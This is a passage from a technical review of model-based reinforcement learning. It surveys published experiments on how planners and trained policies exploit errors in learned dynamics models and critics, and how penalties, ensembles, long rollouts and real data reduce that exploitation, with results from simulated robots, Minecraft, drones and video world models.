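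In experiments on simulated robots, with models learned from five episodes, planners clearly exploited the model more when there were more controls. On a cart-pole task with one control, neither the cross-entropy method nor gradient ascent exploited the model. On a running half-cheetah with six joints, gradient ascent produced plans whose predicted rewards were far above the real ones. The cross-entropy method's plans had a smaller but still noticeable gap. This difference agrees with the false-peak example, where random search rarely finds a narrow error in a space of many dimensions.

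An actor trained by the pathwise gradient follows the same kind of slopes as this planner, so Boney and colleagues' result is a reason to expect the actor to exploit model errors too. Averaging over many states may reduce this exploitation, but their experiments don't show by how much because they did not train an actor.

The results of Boney and colleagues also complicate the idea that replanning protects against model errors. Their agent starts each search from the plan found by the previous one, which saves computation. Successive searches then continue one long optimization, and they found that this made exploitation worse. An actor's weights carry earlier optimization forward in a similar way. A planner that started each search afresh would not carry optimization forward, but it would need more search at each step.

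To keep plans near the recorded data, Boney and colleagues trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder. It receives stretches of recorded states and actions with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible denoiser is

$$g(x) = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla_x \log p(x)$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy data. The correction $g(x) - x$ points toward more familiar trajectories, so the planner subtracts a multiple of $\|g(x) - x\|^2$ from each plan's predicted reward. Take data that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and noise with standard deviation 0.5. The best denoiser is then $g(x) = 0.8x$, and the penalty is 0.04 for a point one standard deviation from the mean and 0.36 for a point three standard deviations away.

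Boney and colleagues tested the penalty on the half-cheetah, using models trained for 300 episodes and replanning at every step. Without the penalty, gradient ascent failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. With the penalty, it averaged 12,796 points. The cross-entropy method averaged 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, although the standard deviations were around 3,000. The penalty left the world model unchanged and only kept plans closer to the training data, so the improvement in gradient ascent is strong evidence that it had failed because its plans fell outside that data.

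When the agent used the penalty to collect data from the start, it learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. Boney and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to a lack of exploration. A planner that avoids unfamiliar actions doesn't collect the data that would correct the model's predictions for them.

A DeepMind team used another way to isolate the model's errors in *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*. They ran the same planner once with the true physics simulator as its model and once with a learned dynamics model. The reward function was known and the planner used no critic, so the difference in score shows the effect of errors in the learned dynamics. The learned model had seen only the data of a successful agent. On a four-legged ant, the cross-entropy method gave these scores, where a near-optimal agent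 earns about 1,580:

| Source of candidate actions | Task | True dynamics | Learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad normal distribution | Forward | 780 | 280 |
| Broad normal distribution | Backward | 771 | 108 |
| Policy that imitates skilled data | Forward | 1,291 | 1,222 |
| Policy that imitates skilled data | Backward | 1,218 | 1,097 |

When the planner chose among broad random candidates, it scored 64 percent lower in one direction and 86 percent lower in the other with the learned model than with the true simulator. When the candidates came from the imitation policy, the drops were 5 and 10 percent. The learned model was thus nearly as good as the true simulator for plans that resembled its training data, but poor for other plans.

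The team measured only scores, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from plans that the model overrated and how much from plans that it ranked at random. Scores also depend on more than the model's accuracy. On a small humanoid robot with 20 joints, the planner with the imitation policy did better with the learned dynamics than with the true ones, scoring 338 against 187 when walking forward. Still, the comparison suggests that the source of the candidates can matter more than whether an agent plans. An actor that stays near the recorded behaviour and a planner that draws its candidates from near that behaviour should both encounter fewer model errors.

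### When the planner supplies the data

When an agent combines a policy with a planner, the planner usually chooses the actions, so the policy and critic learn from data the policy didn't generate. This can leave the policy's mistakes uncorrected, which is a different problem from a policy or planner exploiting errors in a fixed model.

The DeepMind team saw a sign of this when they trained a policy and a planner together. The planner took half of the actions, and the policy learned from recorded data by a model-free method. In the hardest task, a robot had to move into one target pose after another. The combined agent got much more reward than an agent without a planner, but its policy on its own did only about as well as that of the agent without a planner. The team thinks the planner's trajectories were too different from what the policy would have done.

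Also training the policy to imitate the recorded actions largely removed the problem. The combined agent then did best both with and without its planner, and the team concluded that a policy can replace the planner without losing performance. On simple walking tasks, the policy had matched the planner even without imitation. These comparisons again measured only scores. A policy trained by imitation could also inherit the planner's use of model errors, although it would tend to average out errors that differ from state to state.

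*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) traces the same mismatch in TD-MPC2 to the critic. The critic should estimate the policy's return, but the recorded actions come mostly from the planner. Suppose the walker's policy favours a lunge because the critic overrates it, while the planner looks three steps ahead and chooses a normal stride. The walker rarely lunges, so the data contain few falls that could lower the critic's estimate. The policy keeps favouring the lunge, and the critic keeps learning from its own estimates for actions the data hardly cover.

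According to the paper, the mismatch delays the correction that should eventually come when random exploration leads the agent to try the overrated action, so errors accumulate during training and the performance gap between policy and planner widens. The planner uses the critic only to judge the end of its plan, so in theory it depends on the critic less than the policy does. But with a three-step plan and a discount of 0.99, 97 percent of a critic error still enters the plan's estimated value. The planner therefore has limited protection against the critic's errors, and its own choices help those errors persist.

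Spieler and Behnke also measured this overestimation, on a task in which a simulated dog with 38 controls must run. They compared the critic's values with the discounted returns of 100 test episodes. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated at first, by less than *TD-M(PC)$^2$* had found, but underestimated by the end of training, so the mismatch doesn't always end in overestimation. BMPC, whose policy imitates the planner, had smaller errors. These measurements cover only the critic's errors, not the whole return gap.

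Spieler and Behnke also tested whether planning reduces the effect of critic errors. For BMPC on the same task, episodes with larger critic errors tended to have lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.74 when the policy acted alone, −0.66 with the full search and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. They suggest that replanning compensates for some errors, and that Dream-MPC encounters fewer of them because it stays close to the policy. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because low returns could also cause large critic errors. If the dog falls for any reason, its return drops below the critic's estimate, which increases the critic's error.

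In another test, they took a critic from a TD-MPC2 agent trained without a planner and used it to value episodes from BMPC's much stronger policy. It gave nearly the same low value to every episode, presumably because its training data had included no good running. A critic from an agent trained with the planner made much smaller errors, especially on the weaker episodes. The planner's wider search had evidently added better actions to the agent's training data. An actor that avoids a model's overestimates may still miss such actions if the model or critic underrates them, and the missed return doesn't show up as a positive return gap.

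## Experiments that limit exploitation, and what they show about its cause

Boney and colleagues fixed a failing planner by penalizing unfamiliar plans, which was strong evidence that such plans had caused the failure. Remedies for trained actors can provide similar evidence, because if removing a suspected source of error improves an agent, that source was probably doing harm. Shorter rollouts, a higher sampling temperature, new real data and Dreamer 4's behavioural prior all suggest that actors go wrong where the model has little data. But a remedy can work for a reason its designers didn't intend, as seems to have happened with the best-known remedies for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

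### Training against several models at once

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, started from an agent that fits one dynamics network to its experience and trains its policy by backpropagating through imagined episodes of 100 to 200 steps. The agent was given the true reward function and used the plain sum of imagined rewards as its return, with no critic. On the harder simulated robots, training was highly unstable because the policy moved into regions with little data. Ordinary safeguards against overfitting were not enough, because they test a network on data like its training data, and training the policy leads it away from that data.

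They made three changes:

1. They trained several dynamics networks, an ensemble, on the same data. The networks differed only in their initial weights and in the order of the training examples.
2. They replaced backpropagation with TRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far each update can change the policy. At every imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicted the next state.
3. After every five updates, they ran the policy in each network separately. Once it stopped improving in at least 70 percent of them, apart from a short grace period, the agent went back to collecting real data.

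To separate the effects of these changes, they first compared optimizers with a single network. TRPO and a plain policy gradient learned more stably than backpropagation and reached much better final performance. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the gradient estimator, although each agent collected its own data and so trained a different network.

The swap did not stop exploitation. When TRPO trained the swimmer policy on a single dynamics network, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell. The predicted return did not depend on a reward predictor or critic, so the false gains came from the dynamics network alone.

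Adding networks to the learned world model reduced exploitation of its errors. Kurutach and colleagues compared 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks, and performance kept improving with the number. The gains were largest on the half-cheetah and the ant, whose dynamics are harder to learn.

Changing the network at every step makes it harder to exploit one network's errors. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 10 if one faulty network out of five predicts three steps in a row, and loses 1 otherwise. If one randomly drawn network predicts the whole episode, the trick works a fifth of the time and earns 1.2 on average. If each step draws a new network, it works once in 125 tries and loses 0.91 on average. This is consistent with the experiments, in which drawing a network at each step was the most robust method and keeping one network per episode left room for overfitting. Taking the mean or median of the predictions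 did not prevent overfitting, perhaps because it turns the ensemble back into a single fixed model. No way of drawing networks can remove an error that all of them share, and networks trained on the same data probably share some.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping each round according to the policy's real return. This was too cautious, because the agent explored less and its dynamics model ended up worse. An agent that can still collect data therefore benefits from taking a few overrated actions.

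Their full method matched model-free agents using about a hundredth of the real data, but it needed a lot of computation. The humanoid task took about four days on one graphics processor, most of it spent training the networks.

### Penalties where the model is uncertain

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive a penalty for agents that learn offline, from a fixed dataset. They start from an exact formula for the return gap. If the reward function is correct, then

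$$\Delta(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}\,[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,[V(s')]$$

The first average runs over imagined rollouts, $\hat P$ and $P$ are the model's and the real next-state distributions, and $V$ is the policy's real value. $G$ measures how much better the predicted next state is than the real one. In the walker example, the real probability of falling is 0.01 per step and the model predicts 0.005. The walker's real value is about 77, so the difference of 0.005 contributes 0.005 × 77, or 0.39, per step. Over the 125 or so discounted steps of the imagined walk, this adds up to the return gap of 48.

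The agent doesn't know $V$, so Yu and colleagues replace $G$ with an upper limit. They subtract $\lambda u(s,a)$ from every imagined reward, where $u$ estimates the size of the dynamics error and λ is at least γ times the largest possible value. If $u$ never understates the error, the penalized imagined return can't exceed the real return. An optimizer can then no longer gain from false predictions. For every policy π, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ also satisfies

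$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along π's imagined rollouts. The trained policy should therefore do at least about as well as the one that recorded the data, for which the model's errors are small.

A penalty large enough for this guarantee can ruin the policy. For the walker, λ is about 332, so an error of 0.005 lowers the reward by 1.66 per step, while staying upright adds 1. The best policy under the penalized reward is therefore to fall immediately.

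In practice, Yu and colleagues use a rougher penalty. They train seven networks and keep the five with the lowest error on held-out data. Each network predicts the next state and its spread, and the penalty is the largest of the five spreads times a tuned λ. On the standard datasets, rollouts last one or five steps. They chose the rollout length and λ for each dataset by the final return in the real simulator, which an agent learning only offline couldn't measure.

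Removing the penalty had very different effects on different tasks:

| Task | Return with penalty | Return without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, varied data | 6,406 | 6,409 |
| Walker, varied data | 1,916 | 1,421 |
| Half-cheetah must jump, data show running | 4,017 | −981 |
| Ant must run at 30 degrees, data show running straight | 2,531 | 19 |

The first two datasets came from the whole training history of another agent, so they contained both clumsy and skilled movement. On these datasets, the penalty made little or no reliable difference to the average score. It mattered most where the task required the policy to move away from the data. On the jumping task, scores from runs without the penalty varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,625. A penalty based on the network's true error scored 6,984 on the first task and 3,819 on the third, so the rough estimate did nearly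 as well.

Even with the penalty, the policy did well only within a limited distance of the data. The ant's return at 30 degrees was above the best in the data, but at 45 degrees it was 2,571, below the recorded best of 3,169, and at 60 degrees it was 841, below the recorded best of 1,954.

On one hopper dataset with expert behaviour, the penalized agent scored 23.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. MBPO without a penalty scored 56.0, and plain imitation of the data scored 111.9. Staying too close to the data can't fully explain the penalized agent's low score, because a policy that never left the recorded behaviour would have scored about as well as imitation. The predicted spread measures how uncertain a network is, which isn't the same as distance from the data.

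### Ending the rollout instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four dynamics networks and marks a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair sends the imagined rollout to a state called HALT, which it can't leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.

Kidambi and colleagues compared this agent with one that used its model's predictions everywhere. The second agent learned well at first, but after a few hundred policy updates its real return fell on the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker. With HALT, the real return rose almost steadily and stayed close to the return in the pessimistic model, and the model's return never substantially exceeded the real one. On the hopper dataset where MOPO scored 23.7, MOReL scored 108.7.

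The loss from stopping at unknown actions depends on how soon a good policy would need one. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the largest possible difference in return between two policies is 200. The theorem's term for the loss from stopping is at most $200 \times 0.99^T$ if the best policy first needs an unknown action at step $T$, which is 1.3 for $T = 500$ and 181 for $T = 10$. The data therefore limit what the agent can learn. On the walker, MOReL scored 3,709 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,290 with data from an untrained one.

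Both ideas appear in later agents. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts at unreliable transitions, which is equivalent to training in a MOReL-style model whose HALT state gives zero reward.

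### Failure with a perfect model

If these penalties helped by guarding against errors in the learned dynamics, an agent trained with the true dynamics shouldn't need them. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping everything else the same. This made every uncertainty penalty zero, and the agents failed completely on most tasks.

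Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts from a fixed set of starting states:

1. Some states are reachable at the last step of a rollout but never earlier, whatever the policy does.
2. The critic's value for such a state goes into the training targets of the states before it.
3. No rollout continues from that state, so training never corrects its value.
4. The policy favours actions that lead to overrated states, and the overestimate spreads backwards through the critic.

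A critic's values can grow without limit even when every reward is correct. If each step earns 1 and the discount is 0.99, no true value exceeds 100. But if the critic trains on one state and always values the untrained next state 5 percent higher, each update sets the trained state's value to 1 plus 1.0395 (0.99 × 1.05) times its old value. That value passes 100 million after about 400 updates.

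Sims and colleagues estimate that the sampled rewards would have to be around $10^8$ for false rewards in the model to explain the critic's values. The sampled rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. In a simple test environment, correcting the critic only at the unreachable states was enough to restore learning. Their own method makes the critic pessimistic instead of penalizing the dynamics, and it works with both learned and perfect models. They conclude that earlier penalties had helped mainly by restraining the critic, which their designers had not intended.

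The policy still exploits errors here, but in the critic. The finding applies most directly to agents like MBPO, which store imagined transitions from short rollouts. A Dreamer-style critic also estimates the value of the last imagined state, so an offline Dreamer could have the same problem. An agent that keeps collecting data is less exposed to it, because the agent visits some of these states and later rollouts start from them.

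### Long rollouts without a penalty

Lengthening the rollout is another way to reduce the critic's influence. If an estimate uses the critic only at the end of an $H$-step rollout, a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the critic's error remains:

| Rollout length | Remaining critic error, discount 0.99 | Remaining critic error, discount 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99% |
| 16 | 85% | 95% |
| 64 | 53% | 83% |
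| 512 | 0.6% | 21% |

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, built on this idea with NEUBAY, an agent that uses no uncertainty penalty. Its rollouts usually run for 64 to 512 steps, but they end early where the ensemble's predictions disagree too much, and the critic estimates the return from that point on. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as leading penalized agents, and it set new best results on 7. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values, as Sims and colleagues' account would predict.

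NEUBAY keeps one network for a whole rollout, as did Kurutach and colleagues' agent, where this allowed overfitting. NEUBAY's policy has a memory and treats each network as a possible version of the world, so it can learn to identify which version it is in and act accordingly.

Ni and colleagues use a choice between two slot machines to show what a penalized policy misses. The data contain only the first machine, which pays half the time. The ensemble's predictions for the second disagree roughly ten times as much as those for the first, so a strong enough penalty makes the agent play the first machine forever. NEUBAY instead tries the second machine briefly and keeps the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains much more if it is better. If the second machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the penalized agent averages 0.5 per play,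 while an agent that knew which machine was better would average 0.625.

### Real rewards for the critic

Dreamer 3 leaves the actor's training in imagination but trains the critic partly on recorded rewards. Hafner and colleagues introduced this loss to improve the critic where rewards are hard to predict. It works in three steps:

1. The agent draws a recorded sequence and imagines a rollout from each state in it, as usual. The first lambda-return of each rollout estimates what the current actor would earn from that state.
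2. The agent computes a second set of lambda-returns along the recorded sequence. These add up the real rewards and use the estimates from step 1 in place of the critic's values.
3. The critic learns from the imagined returns with a weight of 1 and from the recorded ones with a weight of 0.3.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a lunge succeeds, so the imagined return before the lunge is 10. In the recording, the lunge earned 1 and the walker then lay on the ground, where the model correctly predicts no further reward, so the recorded return is 1. If both losses cover this state equally often, the critic's prediction settles at (10 + 0.3 × 1)/1.3, or about 7.9. The recording removes only part of the error, because the imagined return has a weight of 1 and the recorded return has a weight of 0.3.

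The recorded target can also be biased, because the lunge may come from an older actor. If the current actor no longer lunges, the recorded reward makes the state look worse than it now is. Using fresh imagined returns at each later state limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

The main-text ablations in the 2024 Dreamer 3 paper test other components, so they don't show how much this loss contributes. A related test gives little sign that real data helps. Yu and colleagues trained MBPO on 12 offline datasets, with either 5 percent or no real transitions in each batch. The version without real data did better on 6 datasets and was within one standard deviation on 9. But MBPO's real transitions are single steps, and their training targets still rely on the critic's own value estimates. In contrast, Amos and colleagues trained their critic only on real transitions and found that using critic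 targets from the model slowed or stopped improvement on complex tasks.

### Repairing the model with preferences

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to correct the world model without new recordings. People can easily see that an object has passed through a wall, even when they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. The method asks them to compare imagined rollouts:

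1. It picks starting states with probability proportional to the ensemble's disagreement there and imagines rollouts with random actions.
2. A person chooses the more physically realistic of two rollouts.
3. Training adjusts the dynamics model to make the chosen rollout more likely relative to the other.
4. The method recomputes the disagreement and asks about new pairs.

If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-likelihood of rollout σ under the dynamics model, the model's probability that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is

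$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

Suppose one rollout in a maze reaches the goal in seven legal moves and another reaches it in three by going through a wall. If their log-likelihoods are −3 and −1, the formula gives the legal rollout a 12 percent chance of being preferred. If a person picks the legal rollout, training raises its likelihood and lowers that of the wall crossing. The wording of the question matters, because a person asked which rollout does better at the task might pick the shortcut, and training would then reinforce the error.

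The tests used small puzzles and mazes as well as classic control tasks, and a program that knew the true dynamics gave the answers in place of people. Starting from the same trained model, RENEW did better than choosing starting states uniformly:

| Test | Before repair | Uniform starting states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tiles, 3 × 3, error after 100,000 labels | 1.320 | 0.419 | 0.207 |
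| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, error after 100,000 labels | 0.0377 | 0.0428 | 0.0257 |
| Maze, 10 × 10, correct transitions after 1,600 labels | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Maze, 20 × 20, correct transitions after 1,600 labels | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, uniform starting states made the model worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that inaccurate imagined transitions overwrote dynamics the model had already learned correctly. A preference shows only which of two rollouts is better, and both may be wrong.

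Each label also provides little information. RENEW needed about a million labels to train a model from scratch to an error comparable to that from 1,000 real transitions, so real data are far more efficient where they are available. RENEW improves the model in the regions where exploitation is likely. However, the reported results cover prediction error and uncertainty, not the return of a policy trained in the repaired model, so whether an actor would exploit it less remains untested.

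### Unfamiliar states, the critic and long rollouts

The clearest evidence that unfamiliar states do harm comes from the task in which an ant had to run at an angle, where the actor got almost no return without a penalty. Even there, it is uncertain how the harm arose. Yu and colleagues used random actions in that task's imagined rollouts, so the actor didn't steer them toward overrated states, and any false optimism had to reach it through the critic.

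The critic's contribution to exploitation is hard to isolate because the critic inherits the dynamics model's errors. The walker's return gap of 48 comes entirely from the model's wrong fall rate. If the critic gave correct values for the real environment at the end of a 16-step rollout, the gap would be 5.8, so the other 88 percent reaches the actor through the critic.

Longer rollouts wouldn't help this walker, because a gap of 47 would remain even with a correct critic at the end of 512 steps. Longer rollouts did help Ni and colleagues' agent, whose critic overestimated for reasons specific to that critic.

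Exploitation has occurred at both extremes. Kurutach and colleagues' agent, which had long rollouts and no critic, exploited errors in its dynamics network. Sims and colleagues' agents had short rollouts and perfect dynamics, but still exploited errors in their critics. For an error like the walker's, the most effective change would be to train the critic on real returns. Dreamer 3's replay loss does this only partly, with less than a quarter of the critic's total loss weight.

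## Results from robots, Minecraft and other demanding tasks

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of an agent and measured the effect. Larger systems change many parts at once, and their designers usually report only how often the finished policy succeeds. If training in imagination makes a policy perform better in the real environment, the gain from real improvements was larger than the harm from model errors, but the success rate alone doesn't show how large either was.

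### Minecraft with continual play

Dreamer 3 starts each Minecraft episode with nothing, in a new random world, and has up to 30 minutes to find a diamond. It must first obtain 11 other items, from a log to an iron pickaxe. Each of the 12 items earns a reward of 1 the first time the agent gets it. The agent sees a small image and a list of what it carries, and it crafts each item with a single command.

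Hafner and colleagues trained their agent in ten Minecraft runs of 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. Every run found a diamond at some point, but even at the end of training only 0.4 percent of episodes yielded one. The average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of three agents without a world model.

The actor learned by REINFORCE, and data from real play corrected the world model throughout training. The agent updated its networks once for every 32 steps played, or about 3 million times in total. Each batch started with the newest recordings, followed by random samples from the last 5 million steps.

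This correction is weakest for the diamond. The replay buffer holds five million steps, or about 140 full-length episodes, so at one diamond in 250 episodes it would often contain no diamonds or very few. The reward predictor therefore had little real evidence about the last and hardest reward. Hafner and colleagues published the returns in the game but not the imagined returns.

### Minecraft from recordings alone

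Dreamer 4 learns only from recorded human play, 2,541 hours in all, of which the team kept a tenth for evaluation. It sees much larger images and works the mouse and keyboard as a person does, even for crafting. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long test episodes in which each agent obtained each item:

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4 | Change after imagination training (points) |
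|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 | −0.5 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 | −0.7 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 | −0.6 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 | −0.2 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 | −0.7 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 | −1.3 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 | +0.7 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 | +3.8 |
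| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 | +7.0 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 | +11.7 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 | +12.1 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | +0.7 |

Gemma 3 is a vision-language model pretrained on far more data than the other agents. The agent that imitates with the world model is Dreamer 4 without imagination training. Imagination training changes only the small policy and value networks, so the last column shows its effect.

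Imagination training raised the iron pickaxe rate by 12.1 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in 1,000 episodes. The evidence for the diamond is weaker, because if the two policies were equally likely to find one, the same policy would find all seven about once in 64 such experiments. The small drops on the early items are within the range of chance. In successful episodes, imagination training also cut the time to the iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Imitation still contributed more than imagination training, because copying the recordings with the world model's network instead of a fresh one had already raised the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6 to 16.9 percent.

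The test makes the agent's task easier by giving it a fixed list of 25 subtasks to follow, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds. With a discount of 0.997, a reward 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing now, so the critic couldn't have guided the agent to a diamond from the start. Because of the list, the critic only has to estimate progress on the current subtask.

People playing inside the model that Dreamer 4 trained in completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes blur or change, which could affect reward because the agent earns it for obtaining items. The policy evidently improved despite these errors, but the 12.1-point gain is a net figure. It could be, for example, a real improvement of 20 points less 8 points lost to exploitation. The team updated the actor with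 PMPO and a behavioural prior. They did not report how often the policy succeeded at the same subtasks in imagination, or how it performed without the prior, so it is unclear whether the prior was needed to prevent a collapse.

### Robots that keep collecting data

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, ran Dreamer 2 on four physical robots without a simulator. One process controlled the robot and kept adding recordings to a store, while another continuously trained the networks on them. The team used the pathwise gradient for the two robots with continuous actions, a four-legged walker and a small wheeled robot, and REINFORCE for the two arms with discrete actions.

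The four-legged robot started on its back. It rolled over after about 5 minutes, stood up 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. Soft actor-critic, given the same time, learned only to roll over. These results come from a single training run. One of the arms learned within 8 hours to move 2.5 balls a minute between two bins, close to the rate of a person with a joystick.

Wu and colleagues turned some of that arm's imagined rollouts back into images. In one, a stationary orange ball became green. The reward didn't depend on colour, so this error would not have changed the imagined return.

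The second arm had trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when sunlight fell across its workspace. It recovered after about five hours of further learning, faster than training from scratch. The four-legged robot similarly needed about ten minutes of practice to cope with being pushed. Both recoveries relied on new data, so DayDreamer's success is weak evidence about agents that stop collecting it. Wu and colleagues reported real rewards and did not compare them with imagined returns.

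More recent work on physical robots also benefits from frequent real data. *WorldSample* (2026) adds transitions generated by a world model to the real ones collected by HIL-SERL, an online method in which people can intervene to correct the robot. The average success rate on five tasks rose from 56 to 82 percent, and the rate on the hardest task rose from 10 to 42 percent. The pretrained world model made poor predictions for the target robot until the team adapted it.

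### A quadrotor that learns only part of its world

Flying a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, through moving gates involves two kinds of prediction. The drone's own motion follows well-understood physics, while the future path of a gate is unknown. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DiffDreamer*, use a differentiable simulator for the drone and a learned world model for everything else. During each imagined rollout, the same action advances both. The actor, with weights θ, minimizes

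$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\lambda_1\sum_t \gamma^t v(s_t) \;-\; \lambda_2 \sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{diff}}_t$$

where $r^{\text{diff}}$ is a smooth reward for motion toward the gate and $v$ is a critic trained only on the reward for passing it, which comes all at once and has no useful slope. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms.

This is a pathwise gradient, but the derivatives of the drone's motion come from known equations. The actor also reads the latent state through a stop-gradient, so no gradient flows back through the actor's response to an imagined gate. This removes one source of long products of learned Jacobians from the rollout formula.

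In simulation, Li and colleagues counted the gates passed in 512 steps, at three maximum gate speeds:

| Method | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDreamer | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| PPO, without a model | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Model-predictive control | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Backpropagation through the simulator alone | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dreamer 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Without the gate reward, DiffDreamer passed only 2, 2 and 0 gates, and without the motion reward 7, 4 and 2.

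Dreamer 3 did worse than PPO, which has no model to exploit. Li and colleagues suggest that it struggled to learn the drone's physics and a rare reward at the same time. Model exploitation is another possible cause, but they did not publish the imagined returns needed to test for it. They describe Dreamer 3's actor as following gradients through the imagined rollout, so this can't count as a result for REINFORCE.

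An actor could still exploit the learned part of DiffDreamer. A real gate moves regardless of what the drone does, but the world model receives the drone's actions as input and could learn a false connection between the two. The actor might then find manoeuvres that bring an imagined gate closer, much as the agent in *Doom* made fireballs vanish. Li and colleagues found that the model forecast gate and target motion over two seconds more accurately than a standard tracking filter, but this check covered only prediction, not return.

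During training, Li and colleagues kept correcting the world model with new simulated flights. They measured the physical drone's parameters for the simulator, then flew the policies on that drone without further training. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the drone and the gates. The researchers call the physical flights a proof of concept and give no success rates.

### Policies trained inside video models

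A video world model generates the camera images that would result from a robot's actions. It can start from a single photograph, so a policy can train in scenes that nobody has built in a simulator.

*World4RL* (2025) trained such a model for each of six robot-arm tasks, using 50 human demonstrations, 50 attempts by an early policy and 50 random trajectories. It then refined the policy in the model without new real data, and the policy succeeded in 93.3 percent of 120 real trials. The clumsy trajectories probably helped by giving the model examples of failure. Every trial of a task also began with the same scene and arm position, which made the policy less likely to enter unfamiliar states. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that real-world success on four tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 percent after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model.

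*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy that takes images and a written instruction. For each task, the policy makes eight attempts of up to 40 steps in a video model, and GPT-4o gives each generated video a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training uses no critic. It uses GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that calculates an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

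This gives rare successes a large weight. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.47 and each failure gets −0.35. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets only 0.94. A video in which the robot's grip closes on nothing but the object rises anyway would therefore have the most influence on tasks the policy can hardly do.

Sharma and colleagues tested the results on physical robots, with 50 trials of each World-Gymnast policy per task. The first comparison is the policy before reinforcement learning, which had only imitated demonstrations. The second trained by reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator:

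| Task | Imitation | Conventional simulator | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

They also tried imitating the successful videos from the same world model instead of using reinforcement learning. This gave only 10 and 17 percent on the two eggplant tasks, so the generated videos were not enough by themselves.

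The gains on the eggplant tasks are large even though those tasks require realistic contact between the robot and objects, which the video model handles poorly. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), who built the model, found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that it reproduced arm movements well but had difficulty with such contact. Sharma and colleagues' method can update the model with new real recordings, but the policy in the table was trained in a model that had not been updated this way. They ran policies in the video model as a safety check before the robot tests. Those runs would provide the imagined return needed to calculate a return gap, but their main comparisons list only real success.

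### How optimistic video models are before any training

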